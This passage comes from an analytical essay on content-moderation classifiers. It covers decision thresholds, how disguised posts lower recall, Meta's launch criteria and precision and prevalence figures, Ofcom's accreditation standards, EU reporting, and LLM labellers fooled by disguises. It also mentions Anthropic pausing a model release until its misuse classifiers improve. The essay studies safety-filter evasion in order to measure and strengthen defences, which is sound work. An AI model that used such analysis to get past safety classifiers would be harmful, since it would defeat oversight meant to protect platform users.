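If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 90%. If R is also half of C_miss, the threshold rises to about 95%. A platform could therefore arrive at the same published figure out of great concern for honest advertisers, or out of less concern combined with a wish to keep the scammers' money. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the documents "present a selective view" of how Meta deals with fraud.

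Other details are harder to reconcile with any version of the rule. Meta blocked small advertisers only after they had been flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, and some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. An advertiser with 500 strikes is very probably breaking Meta's policies, so uncertainty can hardly be the reason for keeping it.

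The most important finding about evasion may be that much of the fraud came from advertisers whom Meta's systems had already flagged as suspicious. Meta estimated in December 2024 that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Many of the advertisers behind them had been flagged but scored below the 95% threshold, so a classifier that was harder to fool would have helped only if it had raised their scores above that threshold.

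Meta has also raised its thresholds for ordinary posts. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content", because they were wrongly removing too much (transcript in Tech Policy Press, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*). For less severe violations, Meta would wait for someone to report a post before acting.

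A platform that raises its removal threshold from 80% to 95% goes from treating one wrongful removal as equal to four missed violations to treating it as equal to 19. The higher threshold also makes evasion easier, because someone whose post scores 97% only has to get the score below 95% instead of below 80%. Waiting for user reports also favours posts that their readers want to see, such as extremist propaganda, because those readers are less likely to report them.

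### What evasion does at a fixed threshold

An invented classifier can show how much evasion reduces detection when the threshold stays fixed. Its scores, like z in the earlier examples, have no upper or lower limit. The scores of permitted posts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). The scores of rule-breaking posts follow N(3,1), so they are three points higher on average.

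The platform sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of permitted posts exceed. This is 0.67 standard deviations below the mean score of rule-breaking posts, so 75% of them exceed it. Then the people who write rule-breaking posts learn to disguise them, and the posts' scores drop by 1.5 points on average, to N(1.5,1). The threshold is now 0.83 standard deviations above their mean, and recall falls to 20%. To restore recall to 75%, the platform would have to lower the threshold to 0.83, which 20% of permitted posts exceed.

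The table converts this to counts for a million posts, of which 0.1% break the rules.

| | No evasion, threshold 2.33 | Evasion, threshold 2.33 | Evasion, threshold 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts caught, of 1,000 | 750 | 200 | 750 |
| Permitted posts wrongly flagged, of 999,000 | 9,990 | 9,990 | 199,800 |
| Precision | 7.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

Lowering the threshold catches 550 more rule-breaking posts but wrongly flags about 190,000 more permitted ones, roughly 345 for each extra catch. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per post, total review time grows from about 90 hours to about 1,670.

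#### Combining the example with the cost rule

The cost rule needs a probability, and the score can be turned into one. The odds that a post with score s breaks a rule are the odds before scoring, multiplied by how much more common that score is among rule-breaking posts than among permitted ones. For these two bell curves, without evasion, that is

odds = (0.001 ÷ 0.999) × e^(3s − 4.5)

At a score of 2.33, this gives odds of about 0.012, or a 1.2% probability, that the post is prohibited. Acting on such a post is reasonable only if a miss is about 83 times as bad as a wrongful flag. That ratio could hold for sending posts to reviewers, but surely not for deleting them.

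To be 95% certain that a post breaks the rules before deleting it, the platform needs a score of about 4.78. At that threshold it would delete about 37 of the 1,000 rule-breaking posts and one permitted post. After the evasion it would delete fewer than one of the 1,000. When violations are rare, a platform that requires high certainty misses most of them, and evasion can make it miss nearly all the rest.

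If a miss is still 83 times as bad as a wrongful flag, the best threshold after the evasion is about 2.41, slightly higher than before, so the evasion doesn't justify lowering it. Posts that score between 0.83 and 2.33 now include more violations, but that range still contains too many permitted posts to make flagging the whole range worthwhile. A threshold of 0.83 would be right only if a miss were nearly 900 times as bad as a wrongful flag. A platform in this position needs to separate the scores of violating and permitted posts again, with a better classifier or other evidence such as account history.

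Real scores don't form such regular curves, and not everyone who breaks a rule disguises the post. But the example shows why a launch criterion based only on unaltered posts can mislead. This classifier would meet a requirement of 70% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, although its robust recall is 20%.

### Meta's launch criterion

Meta described its launch criterion in March 2026, when it announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its content enforcement. Before a system makes real decisions, Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It launches the system only after seeing it "consistently perform better than our current methods". Each model must also meet "specific accuracy benchmarks", which Meta doesn't disclose. Meta keeps monitoring accuracy after launch.

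The experienced reviewers presumably supply the correct answers. If a system is scored by how often it agrees with them, it can't score higher than they do, so the "current methods" it has to beat must be Meta's existing software and ordinary reviewers. This is a sensible way to decide on a replacement, because a system that gets 8% of decisions wrong would be an improvement if the current one gets 12% wrong.

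However, a comparison like this guarantees only that the new system is better than the old one, not that it is good. If the old system catches 10% of coded drug advertisements, a new one that catches 15% passes. Meta's description also doesn't mention a test on posts altered to evade the system, or a pass mark for one. Meta says the new systems can recognise rapidly changing code words and slang, which should make some evasion harder, but it gives no measurements of how well they do this.

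Whether the comparison includes such posts could decide which system wins. Suppose the old system has 65% recall on unaltered posts and 45% on disguised ones, while the new one has 75% and 20%, and their false-positive rates are the same. If a share e of rule-breaking posts is disguised, overall recall is

old system: 65% − 20% × e
new system: 75% − 55% × e

The new system is better as long as e is below about 29%. Above that, it is worse than the software it would replace, even though it did better in every test on unaltered posts. Testers would need to estimate e as well as both recall figures, and e may grow after launch if people discover that disguises now work better.

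Meta intends to use its new AI systems for work it says suits them, including in areas such as drug sales and scams "where adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics" (Meta, 2026).

#### The published results

Meta published several early test results with the announcement, but each lacks information needed to judge the system's recall.

| Result | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, which no review team had caught | The total number of attempts |
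| Caught at least twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes | The share that either of them caught |
| Cut user reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80% | Whether the impersonators switched to less famous people |
| Cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7% | The number of views before the change |

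The new system caught at least 90% of the solicitation if the review teams had caught 45%, but it may have missed 80% if they had caught only 10%.

The celebrity and advertising results are the most relevant to evasion, because they come from the live service, where some scammers were presumably trying to avoid detection. However, they cover only a limited period, and a scammer who has just lost an account may need time to work out why. The 7% reduction in views of rule-breaking material is modest, and it is the only result in the table that measures how much of that material people still saw.

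### The 13% and 10% figures

Meta later claimed that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. This is closer to a launch criterion because it covers both kinds of error and compares the systems with people. But the improvements are small. If reviewers made 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the systems would make 87. If reviewers found 60% of the violations they were shown, the systems would find 66%, and disguised posts could easily cancel out that gain.

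A system that makes fewer mistakes per decision can still make more mistakes in total, because software can make more decisions than people can. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision, the total rises once the number of decisions grows by more than 15%. The mistakes may also be easier to exploit. Human reviewers differ, so a disguised post that gets past one may fail with the next. If one model makes all the decisions, a disguise that works once will probably keep working until the platform changes something.

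In November 2026 Meta attributed the figures to its "latest tests", but Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that the company had already given the same two numbers to the Financial Times, which reported on the changes in June. Either the later tests produced identical results or Meta was repeating the old ones.

Employees who spoke to the Guardian, however, called the change "a mess", Harrison Dupré reports. Some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size, and one employee who tried to contact colleagues about a problem found that their teams no longer existed. Users whose posts the systems had wrongly removed found it harder to get them restored. These accounts come from a few unnamed people who may have reasons to dislike the change, and they include no error rates. But employees see failures that an average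 doesn't show, and a test that compares a model's decisions with a reviewer's may not measure how long it takes to reverse a mistake.

Appeals also affect the threshold, since a mistake that Meta corrects within an hour does much less harm than one it never corrects. Meta said in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In July, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users who had lost accounts by mistake often could appeal only to more AI. Both can be true if few appeals reach a person. In that case, C_wrong is higher than Meta may have assumed, and its thresholds for disabling accounts should be higher too.

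### Wrongful takedowns during the 2026 elections

Wallace describes several cases from the autumn of 2026 in which Meta blamed its own systems for restricting political accounts. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Administrators could not regain access for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly suspended the account. A Florida Senate candidate also faced restrictions that Meta attributed to errors.

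In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. The campaign also cited automatic translations that had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in comments about the opposing candidate, Flávio Bolsonaro. The court told Meta not to favour either candidate and threatened to fine it about $98,000 a day. Meta denied any unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later said it had also been treated unfairly.

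These cases are poor evidence about the new LLM moderators. The translation errors had nothing to do with moderation, and the No Kings suspension came from software that looks for suspicious behaviour, so a model that judged only the content of posts might not have suspended the account. A handful of prominent mistakes also can't establish an error rate on services with billions of posts.

The harm done by a mistake varies enormously. Losing an account for 90 minutes is a nuisance on most days, but No Kings lost its account on the day it was using it to encourage early voting. A platform that sets one threshold from the average harm will act too readily against such accounts. The 17 measures Meta listed for the Brazilian court included human review, within two hours, of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. This reduces the harm of a wrongful restriction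 without making the system more lenient towards scammers. It wouldn't have helped No Kings much, though, because its suspension lasted only 90 minutes.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, had warned in October that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems worked or were tested. Wallace quotes its view that relying mainly on such systems in a fast-moving election "remains an untested proposition".

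### Checking the system after launch

Meta publishes some measurements from after launch, mainly precision. To measure it, people label a sample of the content that the company acted on, sometimes with two people per item and a third to settle disagreements, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first results, over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

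About one removal in eleven on Facebook was therefore wrong. Meta also reports its mistakes as a share of everything people posted, and that share was less than 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025. Because people post hundreds of billions of times in a quarter, this rate still allows for more than a hundred million wrongful removals.

If a platform deleted posts only when it was at least 95% certain, and its probability estimates were accurate, at least 95% of its deletions would be correct. Meta's 91% precision suggests that it removes many posts on weaker evidence, or that its systems or reviewers are less reliable than they seem. The 95% threshold in the Reuters documents applied to banning advertisers, while the 91% covers posts and includes decisions made by people, so the two figures don't conflict.

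Precision is a poor indicator of evasion because it doesn't count the rule-breaking posts that the system misses. In the bell-curve example with a deletion threshold of 4.78, the platform deletes 37 rule-breaking posts and one permitted one, so its precision is about 98%. If half of the people who break the rules start disguising their posts, the platform deletes only about 19 rule-breaking posts. Recall halves, but precision falls only to about 96%.

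Prevalence is more useful because it is measured from a sample of what people see, which includes posts the system missed. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta credits large language models with lowering the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08%. Material that got past the older systems thus fell by roughly a quarter to a third, which is probably the best public evidence that the new systems work on the live service.

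Prevalence figures also depend on how they are measured. On Instagram, the same kind of content appeared to become more common in late 2025 because Meta had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), from March, added that AI would also help to measure prevalence and that the next reports would reflect this. Part of the later drop on Facebook could therefore come from the new way of measuring. More seriously, if similar models remove posts and label the samples, a disguise that fools one may fool the other, and the post would stay up and be counted as harmless. People would have to label at least part of the sample to find out how often this happens.

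Monitoring can also catch faults that no launch test would have found. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company calls "a very brief period". The system had presumably passed its tests before the bug appeared.

### Anthropic's pause

A launch criterion is more credible if it has stopped a launch. The AI company Anthropic gave an example in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists, among the company's recent safety measures, a pause in the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. These classifiers are filters around its language models, intended to stop people from using them for harmful purposes such as hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei, the company's chief executive,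 as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

The quoted passage doesn't include a number for that standard or describe how Anthropic tested the classifiers, so outsiders can't tell how far short they fell. A chatbot's filters also differ from a social network's because they can stop harmful material before it exists. But a platform could still copy Anthropic's approach of tying the standard to the harm that a miss could do. Meta asks whether a new system is better than the current one, and a slightly improved filter would pass that test. Under Anthropic's standard, a filter that was good enough for the last model may not be good enough for the next, because C_miss in the cost rule rises as the models become more capable.

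## What accuracy and robustness do regulators require?

Companies choose their own launch criteria and rarely publish them, so outside requirements could matter a lot. So far, regulators have mostly asked for evidence and disclosure. A British scheme grades how well developers have tested tools for detecting terrorism and child abuse content. The European Union requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Neither the EU reporting duty nor the draft of the British scheme sets a minimum recall, even for undisguised content.

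### The British standards

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice, an order that makes an online service use a particular detection tool. A notice about terrorism content can cover only public posts. A notice about child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) can also cover private messages, and it can require the service to try to develop or find a suitable tool instead of using an existing one. Any existing tool that Ofcom orders a service to use must be accredited, meaning that Ofcom or an assessor it appoints has found that the tool meets minimum standards of accuracy.

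Ofcom issued no notices in 2025 because the minimum standards of accuracy did not exist yet, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*. Ofcom sent the government its advice on 8 May 2026, and the government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. The Secretary of State made the final decision, so the published standards may differ from the draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026). The draft has four principles, divided into 16 objectives.

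| Principle | What the developer has to show | Objectives | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | The tool detects the content, and thorough, repeatable tests support this | 4 | 30% |
| Fairness | The developer has looked for bias and reduced it, and people can understand the tool's decisions | 3 | 30% |
| Robustness | The tool is secure, works reliably, recovers from failures and withstands attacks | 5 | 30% |
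| Maintainability | The developer monitors the tool and can update it without making it worse | 4 | 10% |

The standards apply only to tools that Ofcom might require in a notice, so a platform doesn't need accreditation for the classifiers it already uses. Several companies told Ofcom that tools built in-house work best, and Ofcom replied that it would be unlikely to issue a notice to a service whose own tools were effective enough. Ofcom also accepted that suitable technology may not exist yet.

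### How a tool passes

The assessor asks the developer several questions under each objective and grades the evidence. Robust and comprehensive evidence earns 5 points, evidence with notable limitations earns 1, and missing or misleading evidence earns 0. The score for an objective is

score = points earned ÷ (5 × number of questions) × 100

The score for a principle uses the same formula, with all of that principle's questions counted together. To pass, a tool needs at least

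- 80 for the objective on performance metrics
- 40 for every other objective
- 60 for each principle
- 60 overall, using the weights in the table.

The last requirement is redundant. If all four principles score at least 60, their weighted average must too, so the weights never affect whether a tool passes.

The gap between 1 point and 5 matters much more, and it makes the scoring demanding, at least for the quality of the paperwork. If a share f of the answers earns 5 points and the rest earn 1, the score is 20 + 80 × f. A developer with some evidence on every question but full evidence on none scores 20 and fails. Half of the answers must earn full marks to reach 60, and three-quarters must to reach 80.

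Ofcom published illustrative questions showing what would earn each grade. For overall technical performance, a developer gets 5 points for independently verified results on large, varied and representative data, with detailed breakdowns, and 1 point for results on limited data without much detail. Neither grade requires a minimum recall or a maximum false-positive rate, so a score of 80 for performance metrics does not mean that the tool catches 80% of illegal content.

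A developer could therefore earn full marks on that question by showing very thoroughly that its tool catches half of the illegal images. However, the draft also requires the results to show that the tool can detect the content and is suitable for the settings it was designed for. An assessor could use this requirement to reject a very weak tool, but the draft sets no threshold for doing so.

The only metric a developer must report is the false-positive rate. Recall is one of several optional metrics. This follows from the purpose of accreditation, which Ofcom describes as a safeguard against wrongly identifying legal content. That concern is reasonable because a notice can lead to software scanning private messages. But successful evasion produces false negatives, which don't affect the false-positive rate, so a tool that flags almost nothing would still score very well on the required metric.

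Some developers have never seen the material their tools were trained on, because it is illegal to hold. If they can show that this prevents them from answering certain questions about bias, data processing or comparison with human judgment, the assessor leaves those questions out of the score. Without this exemption, the scheme might exclude developers for obeying the law. The exemption also means that two accredited tools may have passed different sets of questions.

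### What the audit asks about evasion

In the draft, robustness covers much more than resistance to evasion. The table shows how the 20 illustrative questions on robustness are divided.

| Objective | Questions | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Secure development | 7 | Coding practices, protection of sensitive data |
| Consistent performance over time | 3 | Heavy demand, results before and after updates |
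| Incident handling and recovery | 4 | Backups, investigation of security breaches |
| Reliable operation | 3 | Different devices, services and network speeds |
| Detection and mitigation of threats | 3 | Circumvention, new alterations, deliberate attacks |

Only the last objective deals mainly with people trying to fool the tool. Its first question is how the developer reduces the risk of circumvention, including through tests of false positives and false negatives. The second is how the developer adapts the tool to new kinds of alteration as they emerge. The third calls for simulations of advanced attacks, including evasion attacks.

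A developer needs 6 of the 15 points available for these three answers to reach the pass mark of 40%. It could get 5 points for the first question, 1 for the second and 0 for the third, and still pass. It would then need at least 54 of the 85 points available for the other 17 robustness questions to bring the whole principle up to 60. A tool could therefore meet the draft standard for robustness without any acceptable evidence that it withstands deliberate attacks.

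These questions are only examples, so Ofcom could close this gap by asking more questions about attacks. It could also set a separate pass mark for the third question, but that would mean changing the standards themselves.

Full marks for the third question require suitable defences, detailed documentation, regular testing and proactive measures, but they may not show much about how hard the tool is to evade. Ofcom expects records of the simulated attacks and their results, but its examples don't specify how many tries the attacker gets, what feedback it sees, or whether people can still understand the altered material. A developer who simulates a weak attacker will get better results, as the EvoHarmBench experiments with different rewriting models showed.

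Answering some of the questions under the other principles may reveal cruder forms of evasion. One question is how the tool's performance changes with properties of its input, such as an image's resolution, colour depth and colour channels, or a text's length and vocabulary. A developer who tests these properly should notice if the tool fails on greyscale or shrunken pictures, even without thinking of them as attacks. Another question, under maintainability, is what the developer would do about large-scale attempts to manipulate the tool.

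### Independent testing

In December 2024, Ofcom consulted on two options: the audit alone, or the audit plus independent performance testing, in which Ofcom or another assessor would run all the tools of one kind on the same data. In May 2026 it recommended only the audit. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory testing for now because of legal, technical and cost concerns.

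Ofcom was worried about both its own costs and developers' costs. Accreditation is voluntary, so an expensive test might discourage developers from applying. If few tools were accredited, services that received a notice would have few to choose from.

The test data would also be hard to obtain. Much CSEA material is illegal to hold without a specific legal defence, so Ofcom expected it might need agreements with law enforcement agencies. Developers might already have trained their tools on the same images, which would inflate the results. Ofcom would have to keep updating the data as online content changed, and check its quality each time.

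#### What the tests would have measured

The 2024 plan listed ten metrics, but some duplicate others. The false-negative rate is 100% minus recall, and the true-negative rate is 100% minus the false-positive rate. Two more, latency and throughput, measure speed. The remaining four are precision and three metrics that combine the counts of right and wrong answers: accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient.

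Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is especially misleading for rare material. If one image in 1,000 is illegal, a tool that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but has a recall of zero.

None of the ten separately measures performance on disguised content. Ofcom could still have calculated recall on altered images, and its plans for the data mentioned "transformations". But independent testing would have measured resistance to evasion only if Ofcom had put suitably altered images in the test set. Even then, a fixed set would not have tested the tool against attackers who adapt to it.

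Ofcom planned to make the harmless data difficult to classify by including many "near-neighbours" of illegal content, such as adult pornography for CSEA tools and religious material for terrorism tools. It also expected to use a higher share of illegal content than real services have, because otherwise even a large test might contain too little illegal content to measure detection.

#### The arguments over shared data

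The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime in Britain, suggested that testing every tool on the same data, including real abuse images, could help people trust the results. It also wanted the ratio of illegal to harmless content in each test set to be stated. Videntifier, a company that makes matching software, asked for a standard test database or compulsory reporting of results on named industry databases. X wanted tools to be evaluated continuously, including on X itself.

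Precision drops as illegal content makes up less of the test data, so two developers could report very different precision for equally good tools if they tested on different ratios of illegal to legal content.

Google, Videntifier and the games industry body Ukie were among those who raised concerns about the cost or burden of accreditation. Google also wanted developers to have some choice over which metrics they submit. It warned that giving an outside assessor information about detection methods could help people evade moderation, and said that any assessor should prove it can keep such information secure. That risk is a reason to restrict access to the details of a test, but a regulator could still publish the overall results.

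Ofcom rejected requiring developers to test on specified databases, arguing that it would have no straightforward way of knowing whether a developer had run the tests honestly or had processed the data to artificially improve the results. This is a fair objection to shared databases when developers run their own tests, but it applies at least as strongly to the approach Ofcom recommended, in which developers also choose the data. Having an independent assessor run the tests would avoid much of the problem.

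Before ordering a service to use a tool, Ofcom will consider whether to commission independent tests of how well the tool works on that service. These could be more informative than a general test, since the same tool may perform differently on a video app and a messaging service. But they would happen only after the tool had been accredited, and only where Ofcom thought them appropriate.

### Rules for other detection tools

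Ofcom has also proposed wider criteria for "proactive" tools, which look for harmful content without waiting for someone to report it. The criteria are part of Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025), a set of measures to strengthen its codes of practice. The codes can recommend a general kind of technology, whereas accreditation covers a specific product.

Critics objected that the proposed criteria, which included an "appropriate balance" between precision and recall, were too vague. Suppose a fraud detector can be set to catch 90% of scams with 60% precision, or 50% of scams with 95% precision. Either balance might be appropriate, depending on whether the platform deletes the flagged posts or only sends them to reviewers. Setting a single number for every service would overlook that difference. But a platform that has to guess which setting Ofcom would accept can't be sure it is following the rules,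 and users can't easily tell either.

The same wording also does not specify which posts the platform should use to measure recall. A detector could have 90% recall on ordinary scams and 30% on disguised ones. Ofcom could ask platforms to report both figures and explain their choice of threshold, which would clarify the criteria without setting a pass mark.

In May 2026, Ofcom decided that services should use hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. In September, it warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading (Ofcom, 2026).

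Hash matching can stop a picture from being reposted, and reposting is a large part of the harm to its victim. But it can't detect new deepfakes. Some methods also miss far more altered copies than others, so two services that use hash matching could give victims quite different protection.

A matching tool that works perfectly can still remove a lawful image if someone listed it in the database by mistake. Accreditation wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because it covers the tool and not the database. One respondent told Ofcom about multiple wrongly listed items in outside databases, including one run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group. Ofcom said it would consider such errors when deciding whether to issue a notice, and that a notice could require a service to use a specific database.

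Ofcom tightened its rules again on 16 November 2026, announcing in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) that sites and apps must introduce "more robust measures" against this material. "Robust" here describes how strong the measures should be, not whether they have been shown to work when people try to evade them.

### What the European Union makes platforms report

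Google asked Ofcom to use figures that platforms must already publish under the EU's Digital Services Act, and Ofcom agreed that developers could submit them as evidence for accreditation. Article 15 of the Act requires providers to describe their automated moderation and report indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Under Article 42, very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must break these indicators down by official EU language.

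The breakdown by language could reveal weaknesses that don't show in an average. If a system gets 2% of 900,000 English decisions wrong and 20% of 10,000 Maltese decisions wrong, its overall error rate is only 2.2%. But these articles of the Act don't set a maximum error rate, so a platform with high error rates can still meet its duty to report them.

Platforms at first reported in different formats, which made comparison difficult. The European Commission then introduced common templates, and the first harmonised reports came out in early 2026. Even with the templates, the figures are comparable only if platforms check their decisions in similar ways. A platform that has people review a random sample will probably find more mistakes than one that counts only successful appeals, because many users never appeal.

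#### TikTok's 97.6%

TikTok has reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were confirmed correct. If these decisions were all removals, 24,000 of every million were wrong. The figure is useful to people whose videos TikTok might remove by mistake, but like Meta's precision figures, it leaves out the rule-breaking videos that the software didn't remove.

To calculate recall, TikTok would also need to estimate the number of those missed videos:

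recall = 976,000 ÷ (976,000 + missed videos)

If the software missed 244,000, its recall is 80%. If it missed 2,928,000, its recall is 25%. TikTok would report 97.6% in both cases.

Reported accuracy can even rise when the software catches fewer rule-breaking videos. Suppose 200,000 of the million removals were the ones the software was least sure about, and 90% of those were correct. If TikTok raised its decision threshold and stopped making these removals, it would avoid 20,000 mistakes but leave up 180,000 more rule-breaking videos. Of the remaining 800,000 removals, 796,000 would be correct, so reported accuracy would rise to 99.5%.

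Evasion can have the same effect. If people disguise videos the software was already unsure about, those videos fall below the threshold and drop out of the calculation. The software then removes fewer videos, mostly obvious violations, and a larger share of its removals may be correct.

If "automated decisions" also included decisions to leave videos up, missed videos would count as errors, at least if someone found them. But they would have little effect on the error rate, because the harmless videos left up would far outnumber them.

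## Why do test results differ from evasion on real platforms?

Testers know which test posts break the rules, so they can count the ones that get through. A live platform can count only the violations it finds. TikTok's accuracy figure, for instance, covers only the videos its software removed. To estimate how many violations it missed, a platform has to examine a random sample of what its users saw, including posts that no classifier flagged and nobody reported.

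### Estimating what got through

Meta's *Prevalence* describes how the company does this. Its teams draw a sample of content views from Facebook or Instagram, label the content in each one, and calculate

prevalence = sampled views of rule-breaking content ÷ all sampled views

Meta counts views rather than posts because a post that a million people see does more harm than one that nobody sees. The count includes views of posts that Meta later removed and of posts it never caught. It excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram.

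Violations are rare, so estimating their rate precisely requires a large sample. Suppose labellers find five violations in 10,000 views. The estimated rate is 5 per 10,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 11.7 per 10,000.

A platform whose sample contains only a few violations could easily fail to notice that evasion had doubled the violation rate. The 95% margin of error, as a share of the estimated rate, is about 1.96 ÷ √k, where k is the number of violations in the sample. To get within 20%, labellers would need to find about 96 violations. If 0.05% of views contain violations, that means labelling about 192,000 views.

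Pinterest reduces the work by sampling suspicious content more heavily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws a new sample every day, selecting items based on how many views they had and how Pinterest's safety models scored them. To keep the estimate fair, the system gives more weight to items that were less likely to be selected. If two items had the same number of views but one was a tenth as likely to be selected, that item counts ten times as much. In three policy areas, this sampling method raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

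Evasion makes this method less precise. A disguised post gets a low score, so it seldom enters the sample, and it gets a large weight when it does. The estimate is still right on average, but a few such posts can move it sharply from one day to the next.

### When a disguise fools the labellers

A random sample reveals missed violations only if the labellers recognise them. Let θ be the true prevalence, r the share of violating views that the labeller recognises, and f the share of permitted views that the labeller wrongly marks as violating. Then

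measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Suppose a labeller recognises 90% of plainly worded violations but only 20% of disguised ones, and never marks a permitted post as violating. The table shows what happens when users of an invented platform start disguising their posts.

| Per 10,000 views | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded violations | 10 | 4 |
| Disguised violations | 0 | 8 |
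| True prevalence | 10 | 12 |
| Measured prevalence | 9 | 5.2 |

The platform would report a 42% fall in prevalence, although users were seeing 20% more violations.

False alarms raise the estimate instead, and when violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can raise it a lot. If the labeller wrongly marks one permitted view in 1,000 as violating, that adds about 10 per 10,000 views to the estimate, as much as the true prevalence in the "before" column.

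A platform that knows r and f can correct for both errors:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

But the platform has to measure r on posts like the ones its users see. Over both kinds of violation, the labeller's real r has dropped to 0.43. If the platform tested the labeller only on plainly worded posts, it would take r to be 0.9 and correct 5.2 to about 5.8, still less than half of the true 12.

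At Pinterest, a large language model applies the labels. Dobi and colleagues leave the main figure uncorrected and monitor r and f for changes. People check a random sample of each day's items, and the team retests the model on posts that policy experts have labelled. Both sets probably contain few disguised violations unless someone adds them deliberately. Because the labelling model is separate from the models that enforce the rules, a change in an enforcement threshold shouldn't distort the estimate, but the same disguise can still cause both kinds of model to miss a violation.

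Human labellers can also be fooled, especially by a code that only a small group understands. Showing them the account's other posts would help, as would having part of the sample labelled by someone who follows the group.

Prevalence also changes for reasons unrelated to evasion. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% of Facebook views at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

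Outside counts may also differ from the platform's own. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). Meta, however, reported stable prevalence for most kinds of violation in the first half of 2026. The group counted comments, while Meta counts views. Meta also loosened its hate-speech rules in January 2025, so some comments the group considers hateful may no longer break a rule.

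### Facebook's figures for hate speech

In 2021, internal documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that Facebook staff thought the company removed very little of the hate speech on its platform. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports two of their estimates. In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts that generated 2% of hate speech views. In March 2021, another team estimated 3% to 5%.

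Facebook's public figures sounded much better. Rosen (2021) replied for the company in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that its software found more than 97% of the hate speech Facebook removed before anyone reported it, and that hate speech made up 0.05% of views.

These figures can all be true at once. Suppose 10,000 hateful posts get five views each, out of 100 million views of all content. Hate speech then accounts for 50,000 views, or 0.05%. If the platform removes 400 of the posts, and software found 388 of those first, its proactive detection rate is 97%. Yet the removed posts account for only 4% of the hateful views.

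The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) contrasts the internal estimate of less than 5% with Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because the 94% leaves out hate speech that Facebook never found.

A platform can also raise its proactive detection rate without finding any more violations. If software leads to 400 removals and user complaints lead to 100, the rate is 80%. If the platform then makes complaining harder and complaints lead to only 50 removals, the rate rises to 89%. According to Fox Business, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints in 2019 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made the technology look more successful than it was.

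Rosen accepted that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that people should judge the company by prevalence. That is reasonable, partly because Facebook also demotes posts when it isn't confident enough to delete them. A hateful post does less harm if it reaches 100 people instead of 10,000, but an estimate of removals doesn't measure that reduction in harm.

None of these figures measures evasion alone. Because Facebook set a high threshold for automatic removal, much of what it missed may have been plainly worded hate speech that scored just below the threshold.

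### Altered images on two Chinese platforms

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched real platforms for pornographic advertisements altered to get past filters. They collected 4.04 million images from popular posts on Baidu Tieba, a forum, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service, both of which ban pornography.

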